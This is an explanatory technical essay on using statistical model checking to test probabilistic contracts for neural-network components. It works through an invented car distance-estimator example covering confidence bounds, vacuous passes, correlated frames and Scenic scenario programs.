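# Statistical model checking of contracts for learned components

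## Statistical model checking and contracts: the background

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system with random behaviour does what its designers require. An engineer simulates the system many times, checks whether each run satisfies a precisely stated property, and uses the fraction of runs that do to bound the probability that the property holds. The name comes from model checking, which explores every reachable state of a model to prove the property or compute its exact probability. Realistic models often have far too many states for that, and Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, cite this "state space explosion" as an original motive for sampling. Sampling does not prove the property, but it needs little more than a system that can be run.

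That exchange suits systems with learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data. For these systems, the property to check is often a contract, which pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component provides when the assumption holds.

In an invented example, a carmaker builds an emergency-braking system in which a neural network estimates the distance to the car in front from camera images. The assumption of the network's contract is that the car in front is 5 to 80 m ahead and that the weather is within the range for which the carmaker rates the system. The guarantee is that the estimate stays within 10% of the true distance throughout a 10-second run. Because the network can't be expected to be perfect, the carmaker requires the contract to hold with probability at least 0.99, and wants to show this at 99%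 confidence.

### Drawing runs and counting verdicts

The engineers first fix an input distribution, the probability distribution from which a computer draws scenes, weather and the behaviour of other drivers. They draw one scene, simulate ten seconds of driving, feed the rendered images to the network, and record its distance estimates alongside the exact distances from the simulator. This record is called a run, or trace. A run counts as 0 if the estimate is off by more than 10% at any moment while the assumption holds, and as 1 otherwise. The engineers then repeat the process with new scenes, each drawn independently.

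Because the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, their verdicts behave like tosses of one biased coin, and the task is to infer the unknown bias from them. The argument does not depend on the inside of the network, so a large network is as easy to handle as a small one, apart from the time it takes to run. However, the bias depends heavily on the input distribution, and the same network may well have a different bias if more of the scenes contain heavy rain.

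| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | satisfaction probability: the true, unknown probability that a run drawn from the input distribution satisfies the contract | unknown |
| θ | required probability: the value that p must reach | 0.99 |
| n | number of independent runs | for the engineers to choose |
| δ | error probability: the largest allowed chance of a wrong bound or verdict; 1−δ is the confidence | 0.01 |
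| ε | half-width: the largest allowed distance between the estimate and p | for the engineers to choose |

Suppose that 996 of 1,000 runs satisfy the contract. The estimate of p is 0.996, but this is not enough evidence to claim with 99% confidence that p is above 0.99. If p were exactly 0.99, 1,000 runs would contain ten violations on average, and the binomial distribution gives a 2.9% chance of four or fewer. The claim requires a chance of at most 1%. With only two violations, the corresponding chance would be 0.3%, which is low enough to support the claim.

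The procedure also needs a property that can be checked on a finite run. *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* (Zuliani, 2014) gives a typical example from biochemistry, that the amount of a product rises above 40 within the next 25 seconds. The distance estimator's property can likewise be checked on a finite run because it has a ten-second limit.

### Why a proof is rarely available

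Contracts are part of assume-guarantee reasoning, which verifies a large system part by part. If a component has some property whenever its surroundings meet an assumption, and the surroundings do meet it, then the whole system has the property. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, apply this to an automatic braking system with a camera, which must stop the car within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. Under one contract, the brakes and vehicle must bring the velocity to zero in time when given the classification "red". Engineers have tools for checking this contract. The other contract has to cover the neural network that classifies the camera images, and is harder to check.

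Verifying a perception component would require a formal specification of which images show a red light. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^(1000×600×3) values, a number with more than four million digits, and no known formula identifies the ones that show a red light, or a car 40 m ahead in drizzle. Păsăreanu and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for the underlying learning algorithms. Even with a definition, verification would be computationally difficult, because the problem is already NP-complete for simple neural networks, and no known algorithm for NP-complete problems stays fast as the problem grows.

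Proofs do succeed on smaller networks. Păsăreanu and colleagues proved 177 regions of the input space safe for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones whose networks each have five numerical inputs and 300 hidden nodes. In 125 regions the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives specified kinds of wrong advice. Each region is a ball around the centre of a cluster of known inputs that share the same correct advice. Such a ball has a physical meaning when the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but in the space of camera images it contains pictures with similar pixel values, and the carmaker's contract is not about pixel values.

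Learned components also change often, and a proof covers only one set of weights, so a team that retrains every few weeks would have to redo the proof each time. For components that are too large to analyse or that keep learning in use, Păsăreanu and colleagues propose basing testing and run-time monitoring on the contract instead. Statistical model checking is this kind of testing with an error bound. Proofs and tests can also be used together. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for systems with learned components, accepts evidence ranging from explicit proofs to tests.

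*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* uses sampling to estimate the proportion of inputs that cause a network to violate its property. It argues that when violations occur, this estimate is more useful than a failed proof, because formal verification would show only that the network is not verifiable.

### Falsification, estimation and testing

Engineers use simulation to find out whether any run violates the contract, how large p is, and whether p reaches θ. These three questions are easy to confuse.

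Falsification is the search for a violating run. The search can deliberately favour difficult conditions, such as low sun, a dirty lens or a white lorry against a white sky. A violation found this way helps with debugging, but it can't be used to estimate p because it wasn't sampled from the input distribution. It also doesn't refute the carmaker's contract, which tolerates one violating run in a hundred. Finding no violation proves little unless the search was exhaustive. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) note in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* that bounded model checking, which searches for counterexamples up to a fixed length, becomes a proof once that length is great enough, but the known bound on the length grows with the number of states. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that earlier falsification work on systems with neural networks is very useful for debugging, but that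 it is unclear how it can lead to assurance.

The goal of estimation is to find p itself. In the scheme of Hérault and colleagues, the user chooses ε and δ, computes the number of runs from them before the campaign begins, and reports the fraction of runs that pass. This fraction lies within ε of p with probability at least 1−δ. The number of runs grows much faster as ε shrinks than as δ shrinks.

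Testing gives only a verdict on whether p ≥ θ. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) sets up the problem in this form, with separate bounds on the probability of rejecting a system that meets the requirement and the probability of accepting one that does not. No practical number of runs can reliably distinguish p = 0.99 from p = 0.98999, so the paper places an indifference region around θ, a band of values in which either verdict is acceptable. With a band from 0.985 to 0.995, a distance estimator whose true p is 0.987 may pass without violating the test's error bounds. A carmaker that needs p to be at least 0.99 therefore has to put the whole band above 0.99.

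An estimate of p can also be used to test whether p ≥ θ, but the result depends on whether the margin of error ε is subtracted from θ or added to it. Hérault and colleagues accept the claim when the estimate exceeds θ − ε, and use ε = 0.01 in their experiments. With θ = 0.99, an estimate of 0.981 would pass, though the true p could be as low as 0.971. Their rule protects good systems from rejection, but a safety argument has to guard against accepting bad ones, so it must require the estimate minus ε to be at least θ. An ε of 0.01 is then nearly useless to the carmaker, because only a campaign with no violations could pass.

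### What 99% confidence means

If a thousand teams each repeated the whole campaign on the same network with new random scenes, p would stay the same, but their counts and the intervals they report for p would differ. At 99% confidence, at least 990 of those intervals, on average, would contain p. The teams whose intervals missed p would have no way of telling. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, also define the guarantee by what happens over many repetitions of the procedure.

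Confidence is therefore a property of the procedure, not a 99% probability that p lies in the one interval a team has computed. Assigning that probability requires a prior distribution over p, as in Bayesian methods. The mistake is easy to make. Younes and Simmons define one of their error bounds as the probability of rejecting a property given that it holds, but a page later they describe it as the probability that the property holds given that the test rejected it.

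The carmaker's requirement uses the figure 99% twice, with different meanings. The threshold θ = 0.99 allows up to one run in a hundred to violate the contract, while δ = 0.01, or 99% confidence, allows up to one campaign in a hundred to give a wrong result. More runs reduce the uncertainty about p but don't increase p.

Budde and colleagues call a procedure sound if its real error rate stays within the stated bound δ for every value of p. They found that many tools use textbook approximations that are not sound. The problem is clear near p = 1, where safety requirements lie. If 100 out of 100 runs pass, the common Wald interval has zero width and puts p at exactly 1. But if the true p is 0.99, all 100 runs will pass 37% of the time, and the interval will exclude the true value each time.

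D'Argenio and colleagues stress that even a sound method limits the chance of error only for each claim separately. If a carmaker checks a hundred contracts on separate sets of runs, and each check has the full 1% chance of error that the method allows, the chance of at least one wrong result is 63%.

### From event simulations to neural policies

Younes and Simmons worked on discrete event systems whose timing was too complex for the exact algorithms of the time. Their method required only a way to generate sample runs, so others were later able to apply it to neural networks.

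Hérault and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing the tool APMC with the exact model checker PRISM on the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which people around a table share forks and each needs two to eat. With three philosophers, PRISM took 0.4 seconds and APMC took 35 seconds. With 25 philosophers, the model had about 10^24 states, and PRISM took 2,470 seconds while APMC took 531. PRISM ran out of memory at 30 philosophers, but APMC, which stores one run at a time, could still handle 100.

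In *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004) studied deployed systems that engineers can observe but cannot restart at will. Because the set of traces is fixed, engineers cannot choose the error bounds in advance. The algorithm therefore reports a p-value, which bounds the chance of evidence at least this strong if the verdict were wrong, and it may return "don't know". They soon extended the approach to properties without a time limit in *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems*.

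In *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* (2005), Younes corrected part of their procedure and advised anyone who can simulate a system to do so, because the error rate can be controlled only then. In one of the paper's examples, the requirement is θ = 0.9, the true p is about 0.63, and every trace breaks off halfway. On average, 39 traces in 100 show success by then and 61 are undecided. An analyst who discards the undecided traces has 39 successes out of 39 and wrongly concludes, with a p-value of 0.016, that the system meets the requirement. For the same reason, the carmaker cannot drop the runs in which the simulator crashes.

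Legay and Delahaye (2010) warn in *Statistical Model Checking* that the method does not work on models that mix chance with open choices, where the model offers several actions without assigning them probabilities. This restriction matters especially for learned components. Such a model has no single p until someone supplies a strategy that settles every choice. Many tools choose uniformly at random by default, which for a car would mean steering at random.

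Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, used a trained network as the strategy. At each step, the simulator passes the current state to the network, the network returns an action, and the next state is drawn at random. Because the network settles every choice, the resulting process is purely random and ordinary statistical model checking applies. Their test problem was Racetrack, in which a vehicle on a grid must reach a goal without hitting a wall and its commands sometimes fail. Sampling revealed faults that the training score did not show. On one map, 20,000 further training episodes raised the score slightly, but the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical verification of learning-based cyber-physical systems*, used sampling for neural controllers because exhaustive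 search scales badly.

The deep variant requires a formal, executable model of the decision problem, according to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023). The Racetrack networks also received position and speed as plain numbers. The carmaker's network receives images and chooses no actions, so a simulator that renders scenes must replace the formal model, and the braking controller and the input distribution must determine the remaining choices. The coin-toss argument then applies unchanged, as long as everything in the simulated world, including when the lead car brakes, is governed by a rule or a probability.

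## Writing a contract that a simulated run can pass or fail

The carmaker's requirement for the distance estimator is so far an ordinary sentence, but it must be unambiguous for a computer to score thousands of runs against it. Engineers usually write such requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how signals change over time.

The carmaker needs only one temporal operator. The formula always[0,10] φ is true of a run if φ holds at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds. (Its counterpart, eventually[0,10] φ, requires φ to hold at one moment at least.) If d is the true distance, e is the network's estimate and w means that the weather is in the rated range, the contract becomes:

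always[0,10] ( (5 ≤ d ≤ 80 and w) ⇒ |e − d| ≤ 0.1·d )

The arrow means "if … then", so the statement is false only when its left side holds and its right side does not. With a camera that takes ten frames a second, the computer checks the statement at each of 100 frames, and the run passes if the statement is true at all of them.

The time limit lets a finite run pass or fail the contract. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, use an "always" with no time limit. A finite run can violate such a formula but can never confirm it, because a violation might occur after the recording stops. The length of the time limit is also part of the requirement. If a network passes 99% of ten-second runs and its failures are independent from one ten-second stretch to the next, it passes only 97% of thirty-second runs.

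The position of "always" also affects whether a run passes. Suppose the network reports 60 m when the car in front is 40 m ahead, so the brakes come on late and the gap shrinks to 4 m. The carmaker's formula fails this run at the first inaccurate frame. The formula "if the assumption always holds, then the estimate is always accurate" wrongly passes it, because the network's own error shrank the gap until the assumption no longer held.

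People often make mistakes when they write requirements as formulas. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) ran automatic checks on 87 formulas from a study in which 30 people formalised driving requirements with a graphical tool. The checks flagged 19 for logical faults. In a separate survey, a respondent with a background in formal logic had to express that a car's speed goes over 100 within the first 30 seconds and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. The respondent wrote eventually[0,30] ( v > 100 ⇒ always[0,20] v > 100 ), which no car can violate. If the speed is ever 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, the left side is false at that moment, so the if-then statement is true. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, the right side is true at the start. A team can catch this kind of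 error quickly by trying the formula on a few hand-made runs that ought to fail.

### The guarantee and the true distance

A figure such as the 10% can be derived from the rest of the system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues do this for a perception network's guarantee in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They model the controller and the vehicle as state machines, leave out the camera and the network, and compute which sequences of estimates can never lead to an accident. In their case study, an accident is a taxiing aircraft leaving the taxiway. The result is the weakest sufficient condition on the network, meaning that the system is safe exactly when the network meets it. They call this condition an assumption because the rest of the system relies on it, but in the network's own contract it is the guarantee. With the same analysis, the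 carmaker might find that its braking controller tolerates a 20% error at 70 m but not at 10 m.

The formula also contains d, the true distance, which is available from the simulator but not from the network. Some useful properties of perception can be checked without ground truth. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) monitored an object detector and a tracker in CARLA, an open driving simulator. One of its formulas requires that any object detected with confidence above 0.8, away from the image's edges, was also present in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. A car can check this on the road because the formula only compares the detector's outputs with each other. But a network could be consistent from frame to frame while overestimating every distance by 30%, so an accuracy contract needs the true value. Evaluating formulas takes little time. PerceMon's monitor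 took less than a thousandth of a second per frame with ten objects in view, while Goyal and colleagues needed an average of 4.5 minutes to set up and simulate one scenario.

Even in a simulator, "true distance" needs a definition. CARLA reports each vehicle as a box, and Goyal and colleagues found that comparing only the centres of these boxes gives dubious verdicts, for example when a car's corner is in the lane but its centre is not. They also switched from the simulator's exact boxes to a simulated crash sensor for detecting collisions, because inaccuracies in the simulator caused many false alarms. A car's centre is roughly 2 m from its rear bumper. If the network estimates the distance to the bumper and the formula uses the distance to the centre, the mismatch alone exceeds the 10% tolerance at every distance below 20 m.

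### Runs that pass without testing anything

An if-then statement is true whenever its left side is false. A run in which the car in front stays 120 m ahead therefore satisfies the carmaker's formula, whatever the network reports. Logicians call such a pass vacuous. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant first defined it formally in 1994, under the name "antecedent failure". Commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuous passes, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). In statistical model checking, however, a vacuous run can add to the number of successes unnoticed. *ScenicProver*, for instance, counts a run as satisfying a contract if "assumption implies guarantee" holds for that run.

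Dokhanchi and colleagues detect these runs with a second formula, which states that the precondition never occurs. For the carmaker, this formula is always[0,10] not (5 ≤ d ≤ 80 and w), and any run that satisfies it is vacuous. They applied the check to a simulated automatic transmission. One requirement was that after shifting into first gear, the transmission must not shift out of it within 2.5 seconds. In 1,994 of 2,000 runs, the transmission never shifted into first gear. For two other requirements, 1,989 and 1,996 of 2,000 runs were vacuous, and for a fourth, 97 of 307 were.

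These runs came from a search for violations, so their proportions don't describe ordinary driving. But if a random sample of 2,000 runs had the same proportions, a transmission that failed all six relevant runs would still pass 99.7% of the sample. That is enough to claim, with 99% confidence, that p is above 0.99, which would meet the carmaker's numerical standard.

### Two probabilities

Let a be the fraction of runs in which the assumption holds at some moment, and q the probability that such a run passes. All the other runs pass vacuously, so the probability that "assumption implies guarantee" is true of a run is

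1 − a(1 − q).

Suppose the carmaker draws scenes from all driving, the assumption holds in 10% of the runs, and the network violates the guarantee in 5% of those relevant runs. The score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 99.5%, which exceeds the required 99%, although the network succeeds in only 95% of relevant runs. The same network would score 97.5% if half the runs were relevant and 99.95% if 1% were. Adding scenes of empty roads, where the assumption doesn't hold, would therefore raise the score without improving the network. To ensure through the implication that the network succeeds in at least 99% of relevant runs (q ≥ 0.99) when a = 0.1, the carmaker would have to set θ at 0.999.

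The implication probability is useful for adding up risk over all driving because it shows how often a randomly drawn drive contains a breach of the contract. The conditional probability q shows how reliable the network is when the braking system depends on it, and the word "whenever" in the carmaker's requirement indicates that the carmaker needs q. Both figures depend on the input distribution, so *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) makes that distribution part of the contract. A customer can then tell a supplier which inputs to expect and require that, say, 90% of runs satisfy the contract.

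The simplest way to measure q is to draw only scenes that start with rated weather and a car 5 to 80 m ahead. Then no run is vacuous, so a equals 1 and p equals q. The carmaker uses this input distribution, so from here on p is the probability of success in relevant runs.

If the engineers cannot restrict the scene generator directly, they can draw from the wider distribution and discard scenes that violate the assumption. The remaining runs are still independent. With a = 0.1, they need about ten draws for each run they keep, but a discarded draw takes almost no computation if the starting scene is enough to check the assumption. *ScenicProver* uses this approach for conditions such as weather, which can be read from the initial state without running the simulation.

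The decision to discard a run must depend only on its starting scene. An engineer who discards every run in which the gap ever leaves the 5 to 80 m range would throw out the late-braking runs described above, along with the network's worst errors.

Even if the starting conditions satisfy the assumption, it can fail during the ten-second run. If the car in front starts 79 m ahead and pulls away, it leaves the range almost at once, and the rest of the run doesn't test the contract. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) proposes that a deployed system raise an alarm when its assumption fails, instead of passing silently. The equivalent in simulation is to record how many frames of each run satisfied the assumption and report that number with the score.

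### One run is one sample

Suppose the campaign has 459 runs of 100 frames each. That is the smallest number of runs that can support the carmaker's claim, and it does so only if none of them fails. The 45,900 frames are not independent tests. A network that misjudges one frame is likely to misjudge the next, because the frames of one run show the same car in the same weather and light.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives Kish's (1965) usual approximation, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. With m = 100 and a moderate ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The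 45,900 frames are then equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones, and a confidence interval for the accuracy per frame should be about 5.5 times as wide as one that treats all the frames as independent. If ρ were 1, each run would count as a single observation, and the frames would be equivalent to 459 independent ones.

Engineers rarely know ρ. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), which works through a similar case in which 600 segments of brain recordings carry about as much information as 48 independent ones, advises using the number of independent units as the main measure of sample size. For driving, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) assumes that frames are highly correlated within a metre of driving and barely correlated after ten metres. That may be reasonable for traffic around the car, but perception errors can last much longer. *The missing link*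 (2021), which develops a safety case for driving perception, treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but treats errors caused by a reflective car body as recurring for as long as that car is in view.

Accuracy per frame does not determine how often runs succeed, because the way errors are spread across runs also matters. If errors occur independently in each frame, an error rate of one frame in 10,000 causes about 1% of 100-frame runs to fail. If errors come from reflective cars and affect every frame of a run, 1% of runs fail only when the error rate reaches one frame in 100. Two networks can therefore satisfy the contract equally often even though one makes a hundred times as many errors per frame.

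The carmaker's contract concerns whole runs, and each run yields one verdict, so n is 459 and the 1,500 is irrelevant. Correlation between frames within a run is not a problem, because the verdict already covers all 100 frames. However, a single verdict discards how narrowly the run passed or failed, which a numerical margin would preserve.

The runs must still be independent of one another. Cutting an hour-long simulated drive into 360 pieces doesn't produce 360 independent runs, because neighbouring pieces share traffic and weather. Each run needs its own random draw and a simulator reset to a clean state.

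### Perception and control contracts in CARLA

Goyal and colleagues applied contracts to InterFuser, an off-the-shelf AI driving agent, on a three-lane highway in CARLA with two other cars. Their perception contract allows an error of up to 2 m in the estimated position of another car and requires that a car ahead is perceived as ahead. Their control contract requires the car to brake whenever, by its own estimates, the nearest car ahead is within braking distance plus a metre. They generated 144 traffic scenarios, simulated each in two kinds of weather, and checked the contracts on all 288 runs.

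The crash monitor recorded 62 crashes, but the perception contract failed in 169 runs and the control contract in 127. At least 107 runs contained a perception failure without a crash, which the crash monitor alone would have missed. The contracts also helped to locate faults. Immediately before the 62 crashes, perception had failed in 58 cases, control in 52 and both in 51. The researchers split the control contract in two and found that in 45 cases the car did not brake although its planner had already computed a dangerously short distance.

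In three crashes, every contract of the car and its components held, even though the researchers had proved that the contracts together rule out crashes. The contradiction came from the definition of a crash, which led the monitor to record a frontal collision when another car struck the agent's car while changing lanes and dragged it forward.

None of these counts estimates p. Goyal and colleagues chose the scenarios to cover combinations of vehicle positions rather than drawing them from a distribution of real traffic, so 169 out of 288 is not a failure rate for highway driving. The control contract is also an if-then statement, so any run without perceived danger passes it vacuously.

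They also adjusted their contracts after seeing the simulations, weakening those that were too strict and correcting constants. That is good practice for debugging, and the carmaker should do the same on a set of pilot runs. But it can't use those runs as evidence, because a formula adjusted to fit a set of runs will look better on them than on new ones.

### What to fix before the first run

Clinical trials offer a precedent. Kaur (2026) recalls in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that early drug approvals treated the absence of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for sufficiently large trials with plans registered in advance. Kaur also notes that in safety tests of AI models, changing the scoring rule or the sampling protocol can change the measured failure rate even if the model stays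 the same. The carmaker's plan should therefore settle both, along with everything else that could influence the verdict.

| To be fixed | Carmaker's entry |
|---|---|
| Required probability and error probability | θ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 |
| Formula | the one above, with d measured to the rear bumper and checked at ten frames a second |
| Component version | checksum of the network's weights, and the version of the braking controller |
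| Source of runs | input distribution, simulator version and random seeds |
| Number of runs | n, or an exact rule for stopping |
| Exclusions | only scenes that start outside the assumption, discarded before simulation |
| Crashed simulations | each counts as a violation |

The list includes the braking controller because it affects how the gap changes, and so which images the network receives. The plan should also state what happens after a failed campaign, since each repeat gives a bad network another chance to pass.

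The rule for counting crashed simulations can decide the outcome, so a team that chooses the rule after seeing the results can choose the verdict. Suppose that 1,000 runs produce two violations and eight simulator crashes. If the engineers drop the crashes, two violations in 992 runs support the claim that p is above 0.99. If they count the crashes as violations, there are ten violations in 1,000 runs, which do not support the claim.

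Counting crashes as violations is the safe choice. *ScenicProver* shows that its confidence bound holds as long as satisfying runs are not overcounted, so treating an unknown run as a failure can only make the bound more cautious. Dropping the run can bias the result, as with the undecided traces in Younes's example, because a scene with heavy rain and dense traffic may well both overload the simulator and cause the network to make errors. The engineers may repeat a crashed run if the same seed reproduces it exactly, but replacing it with a new scene amounts to dropping it.

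## Describing the operating conditions in a scenario language

The satisfaction probability p depends on both the component and the input distribution, so the carmaker has to specify that distribution exactly. "Ordinary driving in rated weather" is too vague because it leaves out how often it rains, how close the cars are and how hard the driver in front brakes. A scenario language lets engineers state these details in a program that other teams can read and a computer can sample scenes from.

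### A Scenic program for the distance estimator

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, describe a probabilistic programming language, in which a variable can hold a random draw instead of a fixed value. Each execution of a Scenic program produces one scene, together with rules for how the vehicles in it act. The whole program therefore defines a probability distribution over scenes and behaviour. A short program for the carmaker could look like this:

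```
param map = localPath('test_roads.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

sky = Discrete({'dry': 80, 'rain': 20})
param weather = sky
v = Range(10, 30)
gap = Range(5, 80)

behavior LeadDriver(v):
    delay = Range(1, 9)
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=v) for delay seconds
    force = TruncatedNormal(0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 1)
    while True:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(force)

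ego = new Car with speed v, with behavior BrakingSystem(v)
lead = new Car ahead of ego by gap, with speed v,
    with requireVisible False, with behavior LeadDriver(v)

require sky == 'dry' or gap >= 2 * v
terminate after 10 seconds
```

The first two lines load a road map and Scenic's driving library. The next four draw the random parameters. "Discrete" picks from a list with the given weights, so one scene in five is rainy. "Range" picks uniformly from an interval, which gives speeds of 10 to 30 m/s and gaps of 5 to 80 m. Scenic also supports normal and custom distributions (*Distributions Reference*), so the carmaker could replace the uniform draws with ones closer to real traffic.

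The program then creates two cars, and the one called "ego" carries the camera. The program gives ego no position, so by default the library places it at a random point on the road, facing in the direction of traffic. The program places the lead car so that the gap ends at its rear bumper, as in the contract. Both cars use the same draw of v, so they start at the same speed.

A behaviour is a small program that controls one vehicle during the simulation. The lead driver follows the lane for a random time between 1 and 9 seconds, then brakes with a random force. At every time step, Scenic collects the actions of all the vehicles, sends them to the simulator, and reads back the new positions and speeds, so a behaviour can react to other cars. "BrakingSystem" stands for a behaviour that the carmaker would have to write. It would pass camera images to the network and the network's estimates to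 the braking controller.

The "require" line is a hard constraint. It keeps a rainy scene only if the gap is at least two seconds of driving, because the carmaker believes drivers leave more room in the wet.

Fremont and colleagues ran the same Scenic code in two simulators, CARLA and LGSVL. Connecting another simulator requires a library of its object types and an interface that translates Scenic's scenes into the simulator's format. Scenic mainly controls geometry and leaves rendering to the simulator, so how realistic wet asphalt looks depends on the simulator. The same program can therefore have a different p in each simulator, so the carmaker's plan records both the program and the simulator version.

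### How the share of rain decides the verdict

Suppose the network violates the contract in 0.4% of dry runs and 4% of rainy runs. If r is the share of rainy runs, then

p = 1 − 0.004(1 − r) − 0.04r = 0.996 − 0.036r.

When 5% of runs are rainy, p is 0.9942, and the network meets the required 0.99. At 20%, p falls to 0.9888, and the same network fails. It stops meeting the requirement when more than one run in six is rainy.

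A real network's performance can also differ greatly between conditions. Fremont and colleagues tested a car detector trained on images of random driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. It performed significantly worse on images in which one car partly hid another, so its average score depended on how many such images the test contained.

A campaign with 5% rain and one with 20% rain can both produce correct 99% confidence bounds, because each bound is for a different p. The bounds don't show which share of rain is right. If the carmaker reports failure rates for dry and rainy weather separately, a regulator in a wetter country can work out p for its own climate.

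### How rejected scenes change the distribution

Scenic enforces hard constraints by rejection sampling. It draws a complete scene, checks the constraints, and starts again if any fails. In an example from Fremont and colleagues, a program draws x uniformly between 0 and 1 and requires x > 0.5, which leaves x uniform between 0.5 and 1. This is the distribution the program defines, but an engineer who reads only the line that draws x will think x is uniform between 0 and 1.

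In the carmaker's program, the constraint on rainy scenes also changes the share of rain. All the dry scenes pass it. In rain, a car at speed v needs a gap of at least 2v, and a gap drawn uniformly from 5 to 80 m is long enough with probability (80 − 2v)/75. Averaged over the speeds, this is 53%. The accepted scenes therefore contain

0.2 × 0.533 / (0.2 × 0.533 + 0.8) = 11.8%

rain instead of 20%. If rainy runs still fail 4% of the time, p is 0.9918. The program appears to specify 20% rain, at which the network fails, but the campaign measures a p at which it passes.

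The carmaker can avoid this by writing one program for dry weather and another for rain, and choosing the rain program with 20% probability before each run. If a rainy scene is rejected, the program draws another rainy scene, so the share of rainy scenes stays at 20%. Comparing the accepted scenes with the intended distribution is still useful, because some of the constraints don't appear in the program.

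By default, Scenic rejects scenes in which objects overlap or lie outside the permitted area, such as the road. The carmaker's program places the lead car straight ahead of the camera. On a bend, a point 80 m straight ahead is often in a field, so the accepted scenes contain too few bends and too few long gaps. The version Fremont and colleagues describe also requires every object to be visible from the ego car, whose default viewing distance is 50 m. With these defaults, a program that draws gaps of up to 80 m would keep almost none above 50 m, so the carmaker would have almost no evidence about more distant cars. The setting "requireVisible False" switches this rule off.

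Probabilities can also shift when a program chooses among several events. Fremont and colleagues give an example in which a driver who runs a red light has weight 2, while a jaywalker and a parked car have weight 1 each, so the red-light runner is chosen half the time. Where the road has no shoulder to park on, Scenic excludes the parked car, and the red-light runner's probability rises to two thirds.

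Scenic can also discard a run that is already under way. A behaviour may have a condition that must hold throughout, such as a lane-following car staying on the road, and by default Scenic rejects the whole simulation if the condition fails. If the network overestimates the distance, the carmaker's car could hit the lead car and push it off the road. Scenic would then drop the run from the count, so the carmaker has to log such runs and count them as violations, as it does with crashed simulations.

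Rejecting sampled scenes rarely takes long if it happens before the simulation starts. For any reasonable scenario, Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds.

The sampling tool can change the distribution as well. VerifAI, a toolkit that draws scenes from Scenic programs, simulates them and checks them against a specification, offers samplers that search for violations. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes one that divides each parameter's range into buckets and samples more often from buckets that have produced violations. The fraction of passing runs is then a poor estimate of p. Viswanadha and colleagues computed confidence intervals only for Halton sampling, which spreads points evenly over the ranges, because the intervals assume uniform random sampling,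 which Halton sampling approximates.

The difference can be hard to spot in the program. A sample program in *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) declares its speeds and braking forces with "VerifaiRange", which lets VerifAI's sampler choose the values. The carmaker's program uses "Range", which always draws them at random.

### Choices that OpenSCENARIO leaves open

ASAM, a standards organisation in the car industry, publishes two scenario languages under the name OpenSCENARIO. ASAM (2026) intends OpenSCENARIO XML for precise, predictable scenarios and OpenSCENARIO DSL for large-scale testing. According to *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), the two have little in common despite the shared name.

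*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of scenario that such languages can express. A concrete scenario fixes every value. A logical scenario gives ranges of values and may add probabilities. An abstract scenario gives only constraints, for example that a car cuts in from the right on a road with at least two lanes. A concrete scenario is a single test, so it has no distribution to estimate over. A logical or abstract scenario describes many possible runs, but it does not have to specify how likely each one is.

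OpenSCENARIO DSL focuses on abstract scenarios. ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) states that the current version has no built-in distribution function for parameter values. Engineers can call external code instead, and ASAM's *Annex C* sketches how to do this for normal, uniform and Poisson distributions. Without such code, the tool chooses the values, and ASAM's *7.6 Semantics* allows it to choose the next step of a run in any way, as long as the finished run fits the description.

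Suppose the carmaker's scenario allows dry or rainy weather and gives no weights. A tool that picks each half the time will measure a p of 0.978. A tool that always takes the first item on the list will simulate only dry weather and measure 0.996. Both tools comply with the standard, and other tools could produce any value from 0.96 to 0.996. The scenario has no single p, just as a model with open choices has none until someone supplies a strategy. The carmaker can add weights, or it can claim only that p is at least 0.96, which holds for every choice of weather. ASAM warns that the more abstract a scenario is, the less certain it is that another user will reproduce the same set of scenarios.

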